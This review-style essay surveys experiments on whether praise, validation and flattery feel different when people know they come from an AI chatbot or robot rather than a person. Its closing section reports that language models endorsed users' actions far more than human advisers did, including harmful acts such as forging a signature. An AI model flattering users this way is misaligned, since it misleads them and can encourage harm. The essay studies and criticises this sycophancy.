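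People whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were more likely to prefer an AI at the end. Validation may have won them over, or people who were warming to the chatbot may have shared more feelings for it to validate.

### A listener that will not judge

Participants' beliefs before the conversation suggest why some chose an AI. Those who did thought it was almost as supportive as a person and 1.9 points less judgemental on a seven-point scale. Those who chose a person thought people were 2.2 points more supportive than an AI and no more or less judgemental.

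*Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) traces both beliefs to people's doubts that an AI can feel or care. In a pilot survey of 199 people, agreement that humans can judge others negatively averaged 6.2 out of 7, compared with 3.8 for AI. For empathy, the averages were 6.4 for humans and 2.7 for AI. Raveendhran and Foulk argue that these doubts can also help a machine in two ways, and tested both in six experiments with 3,341 people.

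One reason is that people worry less about what a machine thinks of them. In one experiment, 600 people imagined working in a university bookstore and arriving half an hour late because of traffic. They heard a recording of their supervisor being rude about it. They then wrote about the incident to either a coworker or an AI system, and everyone heard the same supportive recording.

Participants who thought the support came from the AI were less afraid of being judged. They also reported less stress, fewer negative emotions, and about half a point less anxiety on a five-point scale. A second experiment, with 1,099 people, added a stranger from a support hotline as another supposed source. Participants still did better with the AI label, so the result did not depend on the awkwardness of confiding in a colleague.

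This label effect favours the machine, and it appears in participants' reports of their own feelings as well as in their opinion of the message. But it isn't clear that the message caused it, because participants rated their feelings only once, at the end, after they had written to the coworker or the AI. Telling a person about the incident could have made participants more anxious before any support arrived. A group that received a bland acknowledgement would have helped to separate the effect of telling someone from the effect of the reply.

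The benefit was also harder to find in real exchanges. In the third experiment, 448 people described a bad encounter from their own lives and received one message from a real person or from a chatbot. Those with the chatbot again feared judgement less, but they were no less anxious, stressed or upset. Raveendhran and Foulk report an indirect benefit, because people who feared judgement less were also less distressed. But the causation could run the other way, since distress can make people expect to be judged. If the chatbot did reduce distress by making people less afraid of judgement, the benefit was either too small to detect or cancelled by something else about the chatbot's support.

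A machine's inability to think badly of anyone may matter more to people who could be blamed for their trouble. Participants in the third experiment described rude strangers and disrespectful neighbours, and their fear of judgement was low with either partner, at 1.4 for the AI and 1.7 for the person on a five-point scale. In the bookstore story it was 3.0 and 3.5. A listener might blame someone for being late for work, while someone who has been insulted in a restaurant mostly expects sympathy.

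### A low bar for empathy

The other advantage is that people expect little warmth from a machine, so its warmth surprises them more easily. Raveendhran and Foulk had 499 people talk to a chatbot based on GPT-4o about a bad encounter. They told half of them that they were talking to a trained hotline worker. Participants then rated the chatbot's empathy from 0 (less than they had expected) to 100 (more than they had expected), with 50 meaning as much as they had expected. The average was 72 under the AI label and 65 under the human label.

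A similar experiment with 294 people gave averages of 59 and 50. Its participants also rated the support as a third of a standard deviation more effective when they thought it came from an AI. In the final experiment, with 401 people, the researchers compared a real human listener with the chatbot and found no difference in how effective the support seemed.

An AI's reply can exceed expectations and still seem less empathetic than a person's. Suppose someone expects to rate an AI's empathy 3 out of 7 and rates it 5, while someone else expects to rate a person's empathy 6 and rates it 6. The AI exceeded expectations, but the person still seems more empathetic. These results are therefore compatible with those of Rubin and colleagues, whose participants found the same reply less empathetic when it was labeled as coming from an AI.

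Both advantages could make praise more welcome when people know it comes from a machine. A shy student might show a chatbot a poem they would never show a teacher, and enjoy its compliments without wondering what it really thought. A warm compliment could also please someone who had expected a dry list of corrections. But the surprise should fade as people get used to warm chatbots, and Raveendhran and Foulk acknowledge that expectations may change with experience.

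The lack of judgement also has a drawback, which matters more for praise than for comfort. Someone who is upset can benefit from a listener with no opinion of them, but a compliment expresses an opinion. If people relax with a machine because they believe it can't think badly of them, they have little reason to believe it thinks well of them. None of the six experiments tested this, because participants were seeking support after a bad experience, not approval of something they had done.

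### Validation under both labels

Li and Shih's *Managing Anger* came closer to a full four-cell comparison, but it tested validation instead of praise. The 1,208 participants wrote about an incident at work that had made them angry, then discussed it with an "expert" in managing emotions. GPT-4o wrote all the expert's messages. Half the participants knew they were talking to an AI chatbot, while the other half thought they were talking to "Emily Carter", a consultant with an invented LinkedIn profile. The researchers added delays and typing errors to her messages to make her believable.

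Under each label, some participants received only cognitive reappraisal, which is help seeing an event differently, for example by considering that a rude colleague might have problems at home. Others also received emotional validation, in which the chatbot named their emotion, accepted it as legitimate and claimed to share it, with lines such as "I feel concerned too". Participants rated their anger before and after the conversation, and afterwards also rated how much the conversation had helped them manage it.

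| | "Human" expert | "AI" expert |
|---|---|---|
| **Success in managing anger (1–7)** | | |
| Reappraisal only | 4.03 | 3.44 |
| Reappraisal with validation | 4.30 | 3.82 |
| Gain from validation | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| **Fall in anger (seven-point scale)** | | |
| Reappraisal only | 1.24 | 0.92 |
| Reappraisal with validation | 1.49 | 1.18 |
| Gain from validation | 0.25 | 0.26 |

Li and Shih conclude that validation narrows the gap between AI and human help, but it seems to have helped by about the same amount under either label, leaving the human label ahead. An AI that validated people did get ratings close to those of a "human" who did not. But when both validated, the gap was 0.48 points, compared with 0.59 when neither did. Li and Shih neither predicted nor tested that small difference, which could easily be due to chance.

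Blunting, the human gain minus the AI gain, was −0.11 for the ratings of success and −0.01 for the fall in anger. As in case B of the invented ratings, the AI label lowered responses without detectably reducing the gain. The anger result is useful because it measures a change in feeling. But both estimates are imprecise. Calculated from the published figures, the margin of error on blunting is about 0.4 points for the ratings and 0.3 for anger, which is larger than the gains themselves. So even with more than a thousand people, the experiment can't rule out that the AI label removes much of the benefit of validation.

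Even the "neutral" condition gave people support, because a patient expert offered them a kinder view of an upsetting event. Only 62 per cent of people in the validation groups identified the difference when asked. The conversations affected positive emotions about equally in all four groups, so the experiment found no evidence that validation or a human label makes people happier as well as less angry.

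The analysis may have exaggerated the human advantage. Li and Shih excluded 87 people who did not believe Emily Carter was human, but had no reason to exclude anyone from the AI groups. If disappointed participants were more likely to doubt her, removing them would raise the average for the "human" expert.

### Compliments in everyday use

All these experiments were brief, except the month-long one with ChatGPT. Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026), in *Generative Confidants*, followed 24 people who already used chatbots for emotional support at least weekly. The participants kept diaries for two weeks, gave interviews and shared 75 of their conversations.

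The chatbots complimented or encouraged 16 of the 24 participants. One told Leigh, a user unhappy with a research proposal, that submitting it at all was "monumental" and showed how resilient Leigh was. In the diaries and interviews, 22 participants described difficult emotions giving way to better ones during or after a conversation, such as feeling comforted, reassured or motivated. Volpato and colleagues suggest that the compliments may have contributed. They infer this from reading the conversations alongside the diaries, but few of the users' remarks single out a compliment as the cause.

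The users remained aware that they were talking to a chatbot. One said it was like talking to a friend, but that this took a suspension of belief. Another said one reason to feel safe with a chatbot was that it "can't form opinions about you". Half the participants worried about sycophancy or becoming dependent on a system that never challenged them.

A study like this can show that people feel comforted by conversations full of compliments they know a machine wrote, but not how much of the comfort came from the compliments. One user found it helpful just to type everything out, and people who open a chatbot at a bad moment will often feel better an hour later anyway. The participants were also regular users, so they probably included few people who had found a chatbot's kindness hollow. Without a group that received plainer replies, or the same replies from a person, the diaries can't show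 whether knowing the source weakened the effect.

### Why the results conflict

The studies differ in several ways that could affect the result.

| Study | Who rated | What was at stake | Did people choose the source? | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Festor and colleagues | Onlookers | Someone else's breakup | No | Slightly lower ratings under AI label |
| Shi and colleagues | Recipients | Their own emotional experience | They stated a wish, which chance granted or refused | Higher ratings, mainly from those who wanted it |
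| Raveendhran and Foulk, bookstore | Recipients in an imagined scene | Possible blame for being late | No | Less distress under AI label |
| Raveendhran and Foulk, "hotline" | Recipients | Their own bad encounter | No | Empathy further above expectations under AI label |
| Li and Shih | Recipients | Their own anger at work | No | Lower ratings and less relief under AI label |

Onlookers may care less about the source because the message isn't for them. Part of the value of support may be that somebody paid attention to you, and only the recipient loses that on learning the message came from a machine. The effect sizes fit this idea. The AI label's negative effect was about a quarter of a standard deviation among onlookers in the clearer of the two breakup experiments, compared with about half among the recipients studied by Yin and colleagues. But the questions and messages differed too,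 and the difference between recipients and onlookers can't explain why the label helped in the bookstore experiments.

What people had at stake better explains the different results. Someone who fears blame may be relieved that a machine can't blame them, while someone who wants to be understood and cared for may miss having a human listener. Yin and colleagues and Rubin and colleagues mostly measured whether people felt heard and supported, which favors the human label. The AI label had the advantage in Raveendhran and Foulk's work because they measured anxiety and stress in a situation where people could easily feel embarrassed.

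Letting people choose the source could also change how much the AI label weakens a message's effect, because experiments that assign a source at random include people who would never have asked for an AI. In the study by Yin and colleagues, the label weakened the effect much less for people who liked Bing Chat than for everyone else. A proper test would ask people which source they wanted and then give them identical messages under different labels, but none of these studies did both.

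These differences don't explain one conflict. In both the "hotline" experiments and Li and Shih's anger study, people talked to GPT-4o about a bad experience of their own, under a human or an AI label they had not chosen. Yet they rated the support as more effective under the AI label in one of the "hotline" experiments and less effective in the anger study. Li and Shih gave their "human" a name, a profile and a career in the subject, and dropped participants who didn't believe she was real. Raveendhran and Foulk excluded nobody, so their "human" group may have included people who suspected a disguised chatbot and resented it. The studies also asked different questions. Li and Shih asked how successful the conversation had been, while Raveendhran and Foulk asked whether people could "really count on this form of support" after bad encounters. A chatbot available at any hour might score well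 on that even if it comforted people less.

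## Praise and flattery from robots

Customers who distrust a salesperson's compliments might accept them from a robot, which earns no commission. *Machine talk* (Chai, Li and Huang, 2026) reports five studies of how customers respond to compliments from shop robots and human staff. Customers were more receptive to flattery from a robot, but they preferred praise from a person.

### Guessing the motive behind a compliment

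Chai and colleagues explain both results by the motives that customers infer. If a shop assistant tells a customer that a jacket looks wonderful on them when it plainly doesn't fit, the customer will probably conclude that the assistant wants a sale. If the jacket does fit, the compliment may simply be kind. In the studies, customers saw human flattery as selfish and human praise as generous, but saw no real motive behind a robot's flattery or praise. A robot's flattery therefore arouses less suspicion, and its praise gets less credit for kindness.

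People seem to look for a motive when another person flatters them. Main's thesis, *Consumer responses to flattery during sales transactions*, gave shoppers scenarios in which a sales assistant flattered them before or after a purchase. Shoppers flattered beforehand responded badly, which is reasonable when the assistant still has something to sell. Those flattered afterwards also responded more negatively than Main thought the situation warranted. If suspicion of sales staff is partly a habit, people could respond better to flattery from a robot than from a person, even one with nothing left to gain.

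In *Bad News?*, Garvey, Kim and Duhachek (2023) found the same pattern with offers instead of compliments. When an offer was worse than expected, customers were more satisfied and more likely to buy if an AI made it than if a person did. When it was better than expected, they responded more positively to a person. Customers thought the AI was less selfish than a person when its offer was bad, and less kind when its offer was good. A good offer has the same cash value whoever makes it, so some of the pleasure must have come from the apparent kindness.

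General coolness towards machines can't explain what Chai and colleagues found, because it would also have made customers less receptive to flattery from robots. The effect of the source seems to depend on the kind of compliment, but showing that praise loses emotional effect when people know it comes from a machine would still require a comparison with neutral remarks, such as "That jacket also comes in blue".

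Being receptive to a compliment is also different from enjoying it, and people's first reaction to flattery may not last. Chan and Sengupta found that blatant sales flattery could annoy customers yet still improve their view of the flatterer in the long term, according to a summary by their Hong Kong university (HKUST, 2010). A robot's initial advantage over a human flatterer might therefore shrink as customers forget their irritation with the human.

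The advantage may also be specific to shops, where staff have an obvious reason to flatter. A friend who admires your poem usually has nothing to sell, so their praise arouses less suspicion, and a machine's praise would still lack the friend's kindness.

### Does a more humanlike robot seem to have motives?

Drawing attention to the robot's thought processes, which Chai and colleagues call "anthropomorphic awareness", made the robot seem more motivated and strengthened customers' preference for praise over flattery. Customers then judged the robot's compliments more as they would a person's. Giving the robot a humanlike appearance did not change the motives that customers inferred.

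This fits the mind-perception view better than the idea that any human cue produces an automatic social response. A face doesn't show why a robot is giving a compliment, but signs of thinking suggest that it might have a reason. If the same is true of chatbots, people could welcome deserved praise for an essay more, and empty flattery less, when the chatbot shows its reasoning first.

Other research on customers suggests that being humanlike does matter, though it measured different things. Garvey and colleagues found that customers saw stronger intentions in a more humanlike AI, so they gave it more credit for a good offer but also more blame for a bad one. *Humans Vs. Service Robots as Social Actors in Persuasion Settings* (2025) reports five experiments in which humanlike shop robots seemed less sincere when they tried to persuade people. In *Robots do not judge*, Holthöwer and van Doorn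 (2022) found that customers in embarrassing situations felt less judged by a robot than by a person, but a very humanlike robot made them feel more judged.

These findings do not necessarily conflict with the result for appearance. "Humanlike" can refer to a name, a voice or a manner of speaking as well as a body. A robot can also seem insincere without seeming to want anything, perhaps because its human face is a pretence. But together the findings make it unsafe to assume that a robot's looks never affect how people take its compliments.

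### The shop has a motive

A shop that has a robot compliment customers beside the changing rooms wants to sell clothes, so the compliments serve the same purpose as a salesperson's. Customers who see no motive behind them are considering only the robot, not the people who decided it should flatter. Similarly, computer users in Sundar and Nass's experiments did not ordinarily seem to be responding to a programmer.

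People can infer a company's motives when they are told that it chose to use AI. *Cost-Cutting or Trust Building* (Ruan, Quan and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments in China. Participants read that a company made a drink either with AI or by traditional methods, then rated how likely they were to buy it.

| Intention to buy (1–7) | Participants | Traditional | AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
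| White tea | 160 | 5.87 | 5.49 | 0.38 |
| Wine | 200 | 4.88 | 4.18 | 0.70 |
| Rice wine | 200 | 5.21 | 4.76 | 0.45 |

In the second and third experiments, people were more likely to think that a company was cutting costs if it used AI, and those who thought so were more likely to suspect it of ulterior motives. The researchers estimated that this chain of suspicion explained only about 0.09 of the 0.70 points for wine and 0.12 of the 0.45 points for rice wine. It had no detectable effect when the company had a good reputation.

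Nobody received a compliment in these experiments, and a label on a bottle draws attention to the company, which a talking robot may not do. Ruan and colleagues also describe research closer to praise, in which customers saw a service robot's empathy as insincere and mechanical if they thought the company was using the robot only to save money.

*Too good to be true* (2024) reports that people sometimes turn down free gifts from robots because they infer bad intentions. In one experiment, a robot greeted people and offered them either a cookie or a cookie with two dollars, while a hidden or nearby experimenter chose its lines. Being paid to take a cookie is strange enough to make people look for a catch. An ordinary compliment in a shop is much less strange, so customers may not suspect it.

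People therefore assume that a robot has no motive unless something prompts them to think further. Customers can already see that a robot is a machine, so telling them would add little. Telling them that the shop had programmed it to compliment everybody might remove its advantage in flattery, and probably would not make its deserved praise feel kinder.

### Warm but inauthentic

Flattery from a machine can arouse doubts even if customers don't think the machine wants anything. In *When Flattery Backfires*, Sun, Liao and Yang (2026) had 167 people talk to a brand's AI agent, which recommended products. The agent used either a lot of flattery or little, and represented either a luxury or a mass-market brand.

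People found the more flattering agent warmer but less authentic. Warmth was linked to a better opinion of the brand and a stronger intention to buy, while inauthenticity was linked to the opposite. Compliments could therefore help or hurt a company, depending on which impression was stronger.

This does not necessarily contradict the idea that a robot's compliments convey no warmth and arouse no suspicion. People can find a compliment fake without finding it selfish, as they might with a recorded message thanking them for their patience. The experiment also had no human salesperson, so we don't know whether a person who flattered customers as heavily would have seemed warmer than the AI, more inauthentic, or both.

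The results were similar for the two kinds of brand, but this is weak evidence that the kind of brand doesn't matter. Each of the four groups had only about 42 people, so the estimated difference in flattery's effect between brands has a margin of error of roughly 0.6 standard deviations. Flattery could have worked considerably better for one kind of brand without the experiment detecting it.

### Praise that improved a motor skill

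These studies of customers all concern opinions and intentions. *Two is better than one* (Shiomi, Okumura and colleagues, 2020) tested whether praise from a machine could improve a physical skill. In the study, 96 young adults in Japan were asked to tap the keys 4, 1, 3, 2, 4 on a keyboard over and over, as quickly and accurately as they could. On the first day, each person did twelve 30-second trials.

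After every trial, each person heard a comment from either Sota, a robot 28 centimetres tall, or an animated version of Sota on a screen. In the praise groups, the machine made remarks such as "your performance is very good, especially if this is your first trial". A simple program chose some of the compliments to fit the person's results, so they would not sound too repetitive. In the neutral groups, the machine mostly counted the trials completed and remaining.

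A third set of groups had two machines. Each spoke one of the two sentences of praise that a single machine would have spoken, so the total amount stayed the same.

The researchers studied offline improvement, the gain in a skill between practice sessions as the brain consolidates what it has learned. To discourage practice at home, they told everyone that the next day's task would be different, then gave them the same one. On the second day, the machines made only neutral comments. The table compares average scores in the last three trials of the first day with those in the first three of the second. The percentages are calculated from those averages.

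| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot** | | | |
| Neutral comments | 155.0 | 160.7 | 3.7% |
| Praise from one | 160.4 | 172.9 | 7.8% |
| Praise from two | 153.8 | 176.3 | 14.6% |
| **On-screen agent** | | | |
| Neutral comments | 145.8 | 150.0 | 2.9% |
| Praise from one | 158.9 | 168.1 | 5.8% |
| Praise from two | 145.3 | 162.2 | 11.6% |

Praise from one machine roughly doubled the improvement, and praise from two roughly doubled it again. There was no detectable difference between physical robots and animations. Each of the six groups had only 16 people, but the differences between praise and neutral comments, and between one machine and two, were too large to explain easily by chance.

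The percentages make the benefit of the second machine look more certain than it is. Averaged across robots and on-screen agents, second-day scores were about 169 for people praised by two machines and about 171 for people praised by one. The two-machine group improved more because it had finished the first day about ten points lower. If that gap was luck, improvement is the right thing to compare. But the machines were already commenting during the first day's training, and listening to two of them might have distracted people and temporarily lowered their scores.

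The comparison between praise from two machines and neutral comments doesn't have this problem. Both groups finished the first day at about 150, and by the second day the praised group had reached 169 and the other group 155.

At the end of the first day, participants also rated whether the machine's comments had made them happy. Those who were praised gave clearly higher ratings than those who heard neutral comments, which is evidence of an emotional effect as well as a change in performance. But participants were asked about the comments directly, so some may have agreed mainly because praise is supposed to make people happy.

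Adding a second robot seemed to help participants improve more, but it did not detectably make them happier. This suggests that feeling happier was not the only reason praise helped them learn. Praise may be more believable when two people agree on it. Participants may have responded to the two robots in the same way, even though identical robots running the same software provide no real second opinion.

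Some of the benefit may have come from the information in the compliments. Compliments such as "since you made no mistakes, your typing is really accurate" told people what they were doing well, which a count of the remaining trials did not. Two of the neutral comments told people that their performance was similar to other people's, which might have discouraged anyone who had hoped to do better. Another group that received the same facts without the approving tone would have helped to separate the effect of information from that of praise.

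Shiomi and colleagues did not test praise from a person. They based their method on *Social Rewards Enhance Offline Improvements in Motor Skill* (2012), in which Sugawara, Tanaka and colleagues trained 48 people on a similar task and tested the effect of praise from a person on video. Shiomi and colleagues conclude that praise from machines improves skills in a way that resembles praise from people, but as with Fogg and Nass's flattering computer, the resemblance is only in the direction of the effect. They say a person's praise might have produced a larger improvement, because an earlier study had found that groups of robots exert less peer pressure than groups of people.

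## Disclosed AI feedback at work and in education

A manager or teacher has influence over someone's career, unlike a robot that praises their typing. In *Source matters, AI anxiety less so*, Marót, Palcsó and Szabó (2026) quote a Reddit user who objected to automated reviews: "I want to know what my manager thinks of my performance, not AI."

### One performance review, four stated authors

Marót and colleagues asked 192 employees in Hungary to imagine receiving feedback from a supervisor. Some read that the supervisor wrote all feedback personally, and others that the supervisor sent AI-generated feedback without changing it. In two mixed versions, the supervisor either reviewed and approved the AI's feedback before sending it or wrote the feedback and then refined it with AI. Everyone then read the same fictional extract from their latest performance review.

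The extract mixed praise with criticism, describing the employee as "strong in meeting deadlines and completing administrative tasks" but also advising them to "pay more conscious attention to joint discussions and communication". Participants responded to the whole review, so the results can't show how much of any difference came from the praise. The question about correcting a mistake concerns the criticism.

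| Average rating (1–7) | Supervisor alone | Supervisor, refined by AI | AI, approved by supervisor | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How good the feedback would feel | 4.76 | 4.48 | 4.43 | 3.86 |
| Work motivation | 4.79 | 4.68 | 4.30 | 3.66 |
| Commitment to the organization | 4.57 | 4.38 | 4.00 | 3.46 |
| Relationship with the supervisor | 4.69 | 4.22 | 3.98 | 3.23 |
| Willingness to correct the mistake | 6.02 | 5.56 | 5.18 | 4.43 |
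| Willingness to ask the supervisor for help | 5.31 | 4.82 | 4.57 | 3.43 |

Participants rated the review worse on all six questions when they thought an AI alone had written it than when they thought the supervisor had. For motivation, commitment and the relationship, a rating below the midpoint of 4 meant that the participant expected the feedback to make things worse. On average, participants expected the supervisor's review to help slightly and the same review from an AI to do slight harm.

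The two mixed versions ranked between the supervisor's unaided feedback and the AI's. Feedback that the supervisor wrote and AI refined did about as well as the supervisor's alone, and clearly better than the AI's alone. Feedback that the AI wrote and the supervisor approved did clearly better than the AI's alone only on questions about the supervisor, such as whether participants would ask for help. The experiment found no detectable difference between the two mixed versions, but it averaged fewer than 50 people per group and could have missed a moderate one.

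The "AI alone" version also makes the supervisor look bad, because he or she passes on the AI's verdict without changing a word. Participants may have been reacting to the supervisor's lack of effort rather than to a machine's opinion of them. This explanation is consistent with the finding that having the supervisor merely check the AI's text recovered 1.14 of the 1.88 points lost in willingness to ask for help.

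Participants who were more anxious about AI expected to dwell on the feedback more, whoever had written it, but their anxiety was not detectably related to any other response. The differences between the four versions remained after Marót and colleagues adjusted for this anxiety. However, they did not test whether the AI label affected anxious people more than others, so that remains possible.

The largest difference between the human and AI versions was about 1.5 standard deviations, roughly three times the drop in feeling heard that Yin and colleagues found when they labelled supportive messages as AI. Marót and colleagues warn that an imaginary review with a prominent label may exaggerate the effect. But only 64 per cent of participants correctly recalled how the supervisor had produced the feedback, and the differences were larger among those who did. The experiment also had no neutral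 review, so it can't measure blunting.

### Feedback in a call centre

*The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier experiment that measured what 265 new recruits did on the job at a large financial company in Asia. The recruits telephoned borrowers to collect overdue payments, and for a month they received daily emails about mistakes in their calls. An AI system wrote the emails for about half of them, and experienced managers wrote the rest. Independently of who wrote the emails, the company told some recruits that the feedback came from a manager and others that it came from the AI.

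The table shows the average amount each recruit collected per day, in local currency.

| | "From a manager" | "From the AI" | Loss under AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrote the feedback | 11,882 | 11,212 | 5.6% |
| Managers wrote the feedback | 10,489 | 9,994 | 4.7% |

Recruits who received the AI's feedback collected 12.9 per cent more than those who received the managers' feedback. Telling recruits that feedback came from the AI reduced collections by 5.4 per cent, whether the AI or a manager had written it. When recruits were told the true source, those who received the AI's feedback still collected about 7 per cent more than those who received the managers'.

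The AI's advantage probably came from more thorough feedback. It identified about 24 mistakes per email, compared with 11 for the managers, and suggested more ways to correct each one. But recruits made less use of this advice when they knew it came from an AI. By the fourth week, recruits who thought a manager had written the AI's feedback had eliminated an average of 18.4 of the mistakes it had found in the first week, compared with 14.1 for those who knew the AI had written it. Marót and colleagues' participants predicted that they would be similarly reluctant to use AI feedback.

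This is strong evidence that a label can change how people work, but it isn't evidence about praise, because the emails highlighted passages where recruits had made mistakes and suggested better wording. In a survey afterwards, recruits trusted feedback less and worried more about losing their jobs to AI when they thought the feedback came from the AI. Tong and colleagues suggest that both reactions reduced learning. Someone showing a poem to a chatbot at home would not usually fear for their job because the feedback came from an AI.

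The AI label did less harm to recruits who had been at the company longer, so Tong and colleagues suggest giving AI feedback to veteran employees and human feedback to novices. But nobody in the experiment had been there more than seven months, so it can't show how veterans would react.

### The same comments from a teacher or a computer

Experiments with students have tested praise more directly. In *Response to Assessment Feedback* (Lipnevich and Smith, 2008), an experiment that predates modern chatbots, psychology students wrote an essay for their course and returned a week later to revise it. About 300 of them received detailed comments that supposedly came from either their instructor or a computer. Half of these students also received a sentence of praise, such as "you made an excellent start with this essay". The experiment therefore had all four groups needed to measure blunting,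 with and without praise from each source.

The students reported their mood after reading the feedback and before revising. The supposed source did not detectably change how praise affected their mood or motivation. However, praise from either source did not detectably improve their mood, so there was no emotional gain for the computer label to reduce. Praised students reported slightly less motivation to do well. The praise may have had little effect on mood because it was a single sentence alongside a page of corrections and came with a reminder that the essay could be better.

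The instructor's praise was also a little warmer, with the student's first name and an exclamation mark, while the computer's version referred to what "the data indicate". This difference should have exaggerated any advantage for human praise, but the experiment found none. However, it could have missed a moderate effect, because with about 75 students in each group, the estimate of how much a computer source weakens praise's effect has a margin of error of nearly half a standard deviation.

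In a follow-up study, some students did discount the computer's praise. According to *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (Vu, Shi and Hsu, 2026), they believed the computer was programmed to give everyone the same positive feedback, so its praise carried no information about their own essays. Current chatbots can refer to details of a student's work, which may answer this objection but not the separate objection that a machine can't mean its praise.

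Vu and colleagues studied live tutoring by text. Each of 27 computer science students had one session with a "human" tutor and one with an "AI" tutor, but the same person played both. The tutor followed a guide with set phrases of praise, such as "Nice work, you did that without help!"

| Median total score | Highest possible | "Human" tutor | "AI" tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of connection with the tutor | 24 | 19 | 16 |
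| Enjoyment | 12 | 11 | 10 |
| Sense of competence | 12 | 10 | 10 |

The differences in connection and enjoyment were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But the interviews support the difference in connection, because 11 students questioned whether an AI could offer real connection or care. One was puzzled that the AI wrote "haha" when it couldn't be laughing.

Some students still found the AI's praise motivating. One valued "nice thinking" because it meant they were on the right track, and another, who lacked confidence, said the AI's compliments made success seem possible. A third thought the AI's compliments were fewer and not very motivating, although the tutor had the same guide in both sessions. These remarks suggest that students can accept a machine's praise as information about their ability while doubting its warmth. The equal competence scores are consistent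 with this, but a study with so few students could miss a real difference.

Several students also thought the "human" tutor sounded like an AI, which may have made the label's effect look smaller.

### Do students work harder for a person?

In *Same Feedback, Different Source*, 148 adults took an online lesson in making pictures with code. An AI wrote all the feedback, with a similar balance of encouragement and suggestions for everyone, but the researchers attributed some of it to a human teaching assistant. They delayed some of the AI-labelled feedback by a minute to match the wait for the supposed assistant.

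Learners who believed that a human assistant had reviewed their code spent an average of 948 seconds on each part of the lesson, compared with 741 seconds for those who received equally delayed feedback labelled as AI. This difference did not pass the strict threshold the researchers had set in advance. The first group did not rate the feedback as significantly more helpful, so a study that only asked for ratings could have missed any difference in effort.

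That comparison also leaves out the many learners who doubted that the assistant was real, and who spent less time than those with the AI label. A rough calculation from the published effect sizes suggests that the believers' extra time and the doubters' lost time almost exactly cancel out, so the human label had little or no overall effect on time among everyone who was told that a person had reviewed their work. People who were enjoying the lesson may also have been more likely to believe that the assistant was real.

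Yu (2026), in *Students' psychological biases towards teacher and AI-generated feedback*, found a difference in the opposite direction. Fifty-two advanced learners of Chinese read the same AI-written comments on an essay, labelled as coming from either an AI or an experienced teacher, and then revised the essay. Those who saw the AI label replaced more words or passages, with an average of 11.0 replacements compared with 7.6. They also rated the comments somewhat less accurate, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

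Yu suggests that students revised more freely because they weren't worried about a teacher's judgement or authority. But they were revising an essay someone else had written, so they had little reason to feel praised or exposed by the comments. Yu also compared four kinds of revision, and the difference in replacements would not be significant after a standard correction for four comparisons. More replacements also do not necessarily mean a better essay.

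The results for students therefore don't consistently show the loss in performance that Tong and colleagues found. This may be partly because students have less reason than call-centre recruits to fear that the system correcting them will replace them.

### Praise as a sign of standing

When a manager praises a report, the employee learns that the work was good and that someone with influence over their pay and prospects has noticed it and thinks well of them. An AI's praise could be just as accurate without showing that the manager had even read the report. Disclosing that praise came from an AI could therefore weaken its emotional effect more at work than in casual conversation, where a compliment has no bearing on pay or prospects.

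Liu and Shi (2026), in *As effective as the teacher, but less motivating*, make a related argument about teachers, whose feedback also signals attention and care. They gave 287 students feedback from an instructor, feedback from an AI, or no substantive feedback, and told them the source. Both kinds of feedback improved the students' revised essays by about 0.6 standard deviations compared with no substantive feedback. Intrinsic motivation, meaning interest in writing for its own sake, averaged 5.16 with the instructor's feedback, 4.90 with the AI's and 4.61 with neither. The AI's feedback raised motivation about half as much as the instructor's.

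Students who felt more connected to the source also tended to be more motivated. But the instructor and the AI wrote different comments, so we can't attribute the gap in motivation to the label alone. The study also measured the effect of feedback as a whole, not of praise on its own.

Some other results fit the idea that people care about their standing. In Marót and colleagues' experiment, the AI label harmed the relationship with the supervisor more than it reduced how good the feedback would feel. In Lipnevich and Smith's experiment, seeing a grade for the first draft lowered students' scores on the revised essay by 3.1 points out of 100 when the grade seemed to come from the instructor, but by only 0.5 points when it seemed to come from the computer. Evidently, a judgement from someone whose opinion matters can do more harm as well as more good. Five of the students Vu and colleagues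 interviewed also felt more pressure or anxiety with the "human" tutor, though some took this as a reason to try harder.

Other results are harder to explain in this way. The managers in the call centre had no say over promotion or dismissal, yet recruits did better when they thought a manager had written their feedback. The recruits were on probation and may have assumed that the managers had more power than was the case. The learners in the coding lesson had even less to gain from impressing an assistant they would never meet, but those who believed their feedback came from the assistant worked longer than those whose feedback was labelled as AI.

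None of these experiments varied how much power the source had. If a company used an AI's ratings to set bonuses, employees might welcome its praise more than a compliment from a colleague with no influence over their pay. They could be pleased about the money without feeling that anyone appreciated them. To separate these effects, researchers could give employees the same praise labeled as coming from a manager or an AI, tell only some of them that the source helps decide their pay, and include neutral feedback in every condition.

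## Flattering advice attributed to a person or an AI

People also ask chatbots whether they behaved badly towards a relative, friend or flatmate, and chatbots often tell them they didn't. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens and tested whether such support has less influence when people think it comes from an AI. One of their experiments compared approving with disapproving advice, each attributed to either a person or an AI, so it can test whether the AI label weakens the effect of approval, which most research on praise can't.

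### How common is unwarranted approval?

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models between March and August 2025. According to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), these were OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and seven models that anyone can download. The researchers calculated how often each model endorsed what a user had done or planned to do, counting only answers that clearly took a side.

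On general questions about personal problems, human advisers endorsed 39 per cent of users' actions, and the models' average was apparently 48 percentage points higher. The models also endorsed 47 per cent of actions that could cause harm, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto work. A third test used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers judge who was at fault. Readers had blamed the writer in every post, but the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time on average.

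The Reddit figure is weaker evidence of sycophancy than it looks, because the researchers allowed only two verdicts and a model answering at random would have sided with the writer half the time. It shows that the models often disagreed with the readers, but not that they favoured the user. The general advice questions are better evidence that they did, although a model typically took a clear side in fewer than a third of its answers to them.

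The comparison with human advisers is also disputed. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), a letter to *Science*, Meng accepts that the experiments show harmful effects but questions the method. Meng's main objection, quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), is that popular online comments and expert advice may not reflect how people treat one another in real life, where they also flatter each other. A close friend might have defended the user as readily as a chatbot did.

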